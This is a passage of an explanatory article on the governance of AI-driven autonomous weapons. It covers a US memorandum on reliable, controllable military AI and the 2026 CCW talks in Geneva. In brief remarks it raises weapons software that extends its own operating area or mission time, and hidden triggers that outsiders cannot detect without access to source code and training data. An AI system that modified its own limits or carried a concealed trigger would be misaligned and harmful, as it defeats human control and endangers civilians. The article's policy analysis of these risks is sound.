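Trump also required that AI for national security be reliable, robust and controllable, and the memorandum defines each word. Reliability is the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions", which a long series of ordinary trials measures. Robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions, and an enemy will try to force the weapon outside them. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A drone without a communications link cannot meet that definition in flight, so the new directive will have to specify whether control before launch is enough.

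The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI. A separate plan is to include a test range, if Congress funds it. Both could improve the evidence, especially if red teams can use the range and independent testers can see the results.

Under another provision, no company may be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. This makes it harder for a hacked or hostile supplier to sabotage a weapon, but it also prevents a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault from switching the weapon off on its own. The Pentagon has already disagreed about reliability with one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, which insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, NDTV reports.

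The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 plans for more autonomy but also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also states that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not contain any. The updated directive would be the natural place for them.

The Pentagon is buying autonomous systems faster. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is to reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent. The Army wants to speed up the introduction of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery or missile systems by the 2028 fiscal year, the National Law Review reports. It adds that a Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational tests. The organisation that wants the weapons would then help decide whether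 they work, while the Pentagon's separate testing office has shrunk.

### The expert text of September 2026

The CCW is also the main forum for international talks on autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, its group of experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. The text was not yet public two days later, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

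The group's chair told delegates that the text contains prohibitions, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability. According to another United Nations transcript, he also explained that a weapon falls under the text's definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition still applies if people choose only a category of targets, such as military lorries, and the software picks the individual lorries.

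A draft from July called for tests in realistic and varied conditions and for weapons that find, select and attack targets predictably and reliably, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft would also have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects the users cannot anticipate and limit.

Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the draft at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. According to the United Nations transcript, France said that the text still lacked both technical details on testing and limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission settings. The lack of limits on self-modification is a serious gap, because restricting where or how long a weapon may operate protects nobody if its software can extend the area or time.

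Turkey joined the consensus but wanted it on record that the text creates no new legal duties. It also said that states should not have to share source code or training data. Without them, outsiders can hardly check whether a system has a hidden trigger or was trained without any examples of snow.

### Two more years without a treaty mandate

In November 2026, the parties held a five-day review conference to decide what to do with the text. They gave the experts another two years to develop an "instrument", which could mean a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, according to Anews. The conference president said the parties chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

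Most states wanted more. In October, 163 had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to another Anews report. Russia led the opposition in Geneva and stalled from the first day, while the United States hesitated to commit to binding rules, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting. Antena 3 also lists France among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, though in September the French delegation had said it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

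Russia argues that existing law applies in full to weapons with AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for extra restrictions. It also believes that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and wants each state to decide how its own people control them. Russia is right that existing law applies, but that law contains no common standard for testing or recall, so under Russia's approach an army could call almost any arrangement "human control". Supporting the claim about reduced harm would require comparing people with machines, and no army appears to have published such a comparison.

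The American delegation gave more practical reasons in September, saying that states first needed to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and that technology and military practice were changing quickly. It proposed more meetings each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states follow the law. These would help with problems such as deciding when an update requires a new review, but states could take part in the exchanges without disclosing any failures.

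The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law, partly by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, such as attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

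For all other autonomous weapons, it would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that is carrying soldiers when the weapon is launched but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The software may recognise the bus correctly and still attack civilians. A tank's status rarely changes in this way.

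This restriction would not prevent a model from misclassifying a tractor as a tank. It would also rule out some lawful targets, such as a civilian lorry full of ammunition, though armies could still attack the lorry with a weapon that a person aims. The restriction makes sense for a drone that nobody can recall, because it removes an error that better recognition cannot correct.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly, where a single government cannot block a decision. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between forums, and South Korea stressed the need to involve all the major states. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind them, but it could set testing standards for the states that joined and for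 manufacturers that want to sell to those states.
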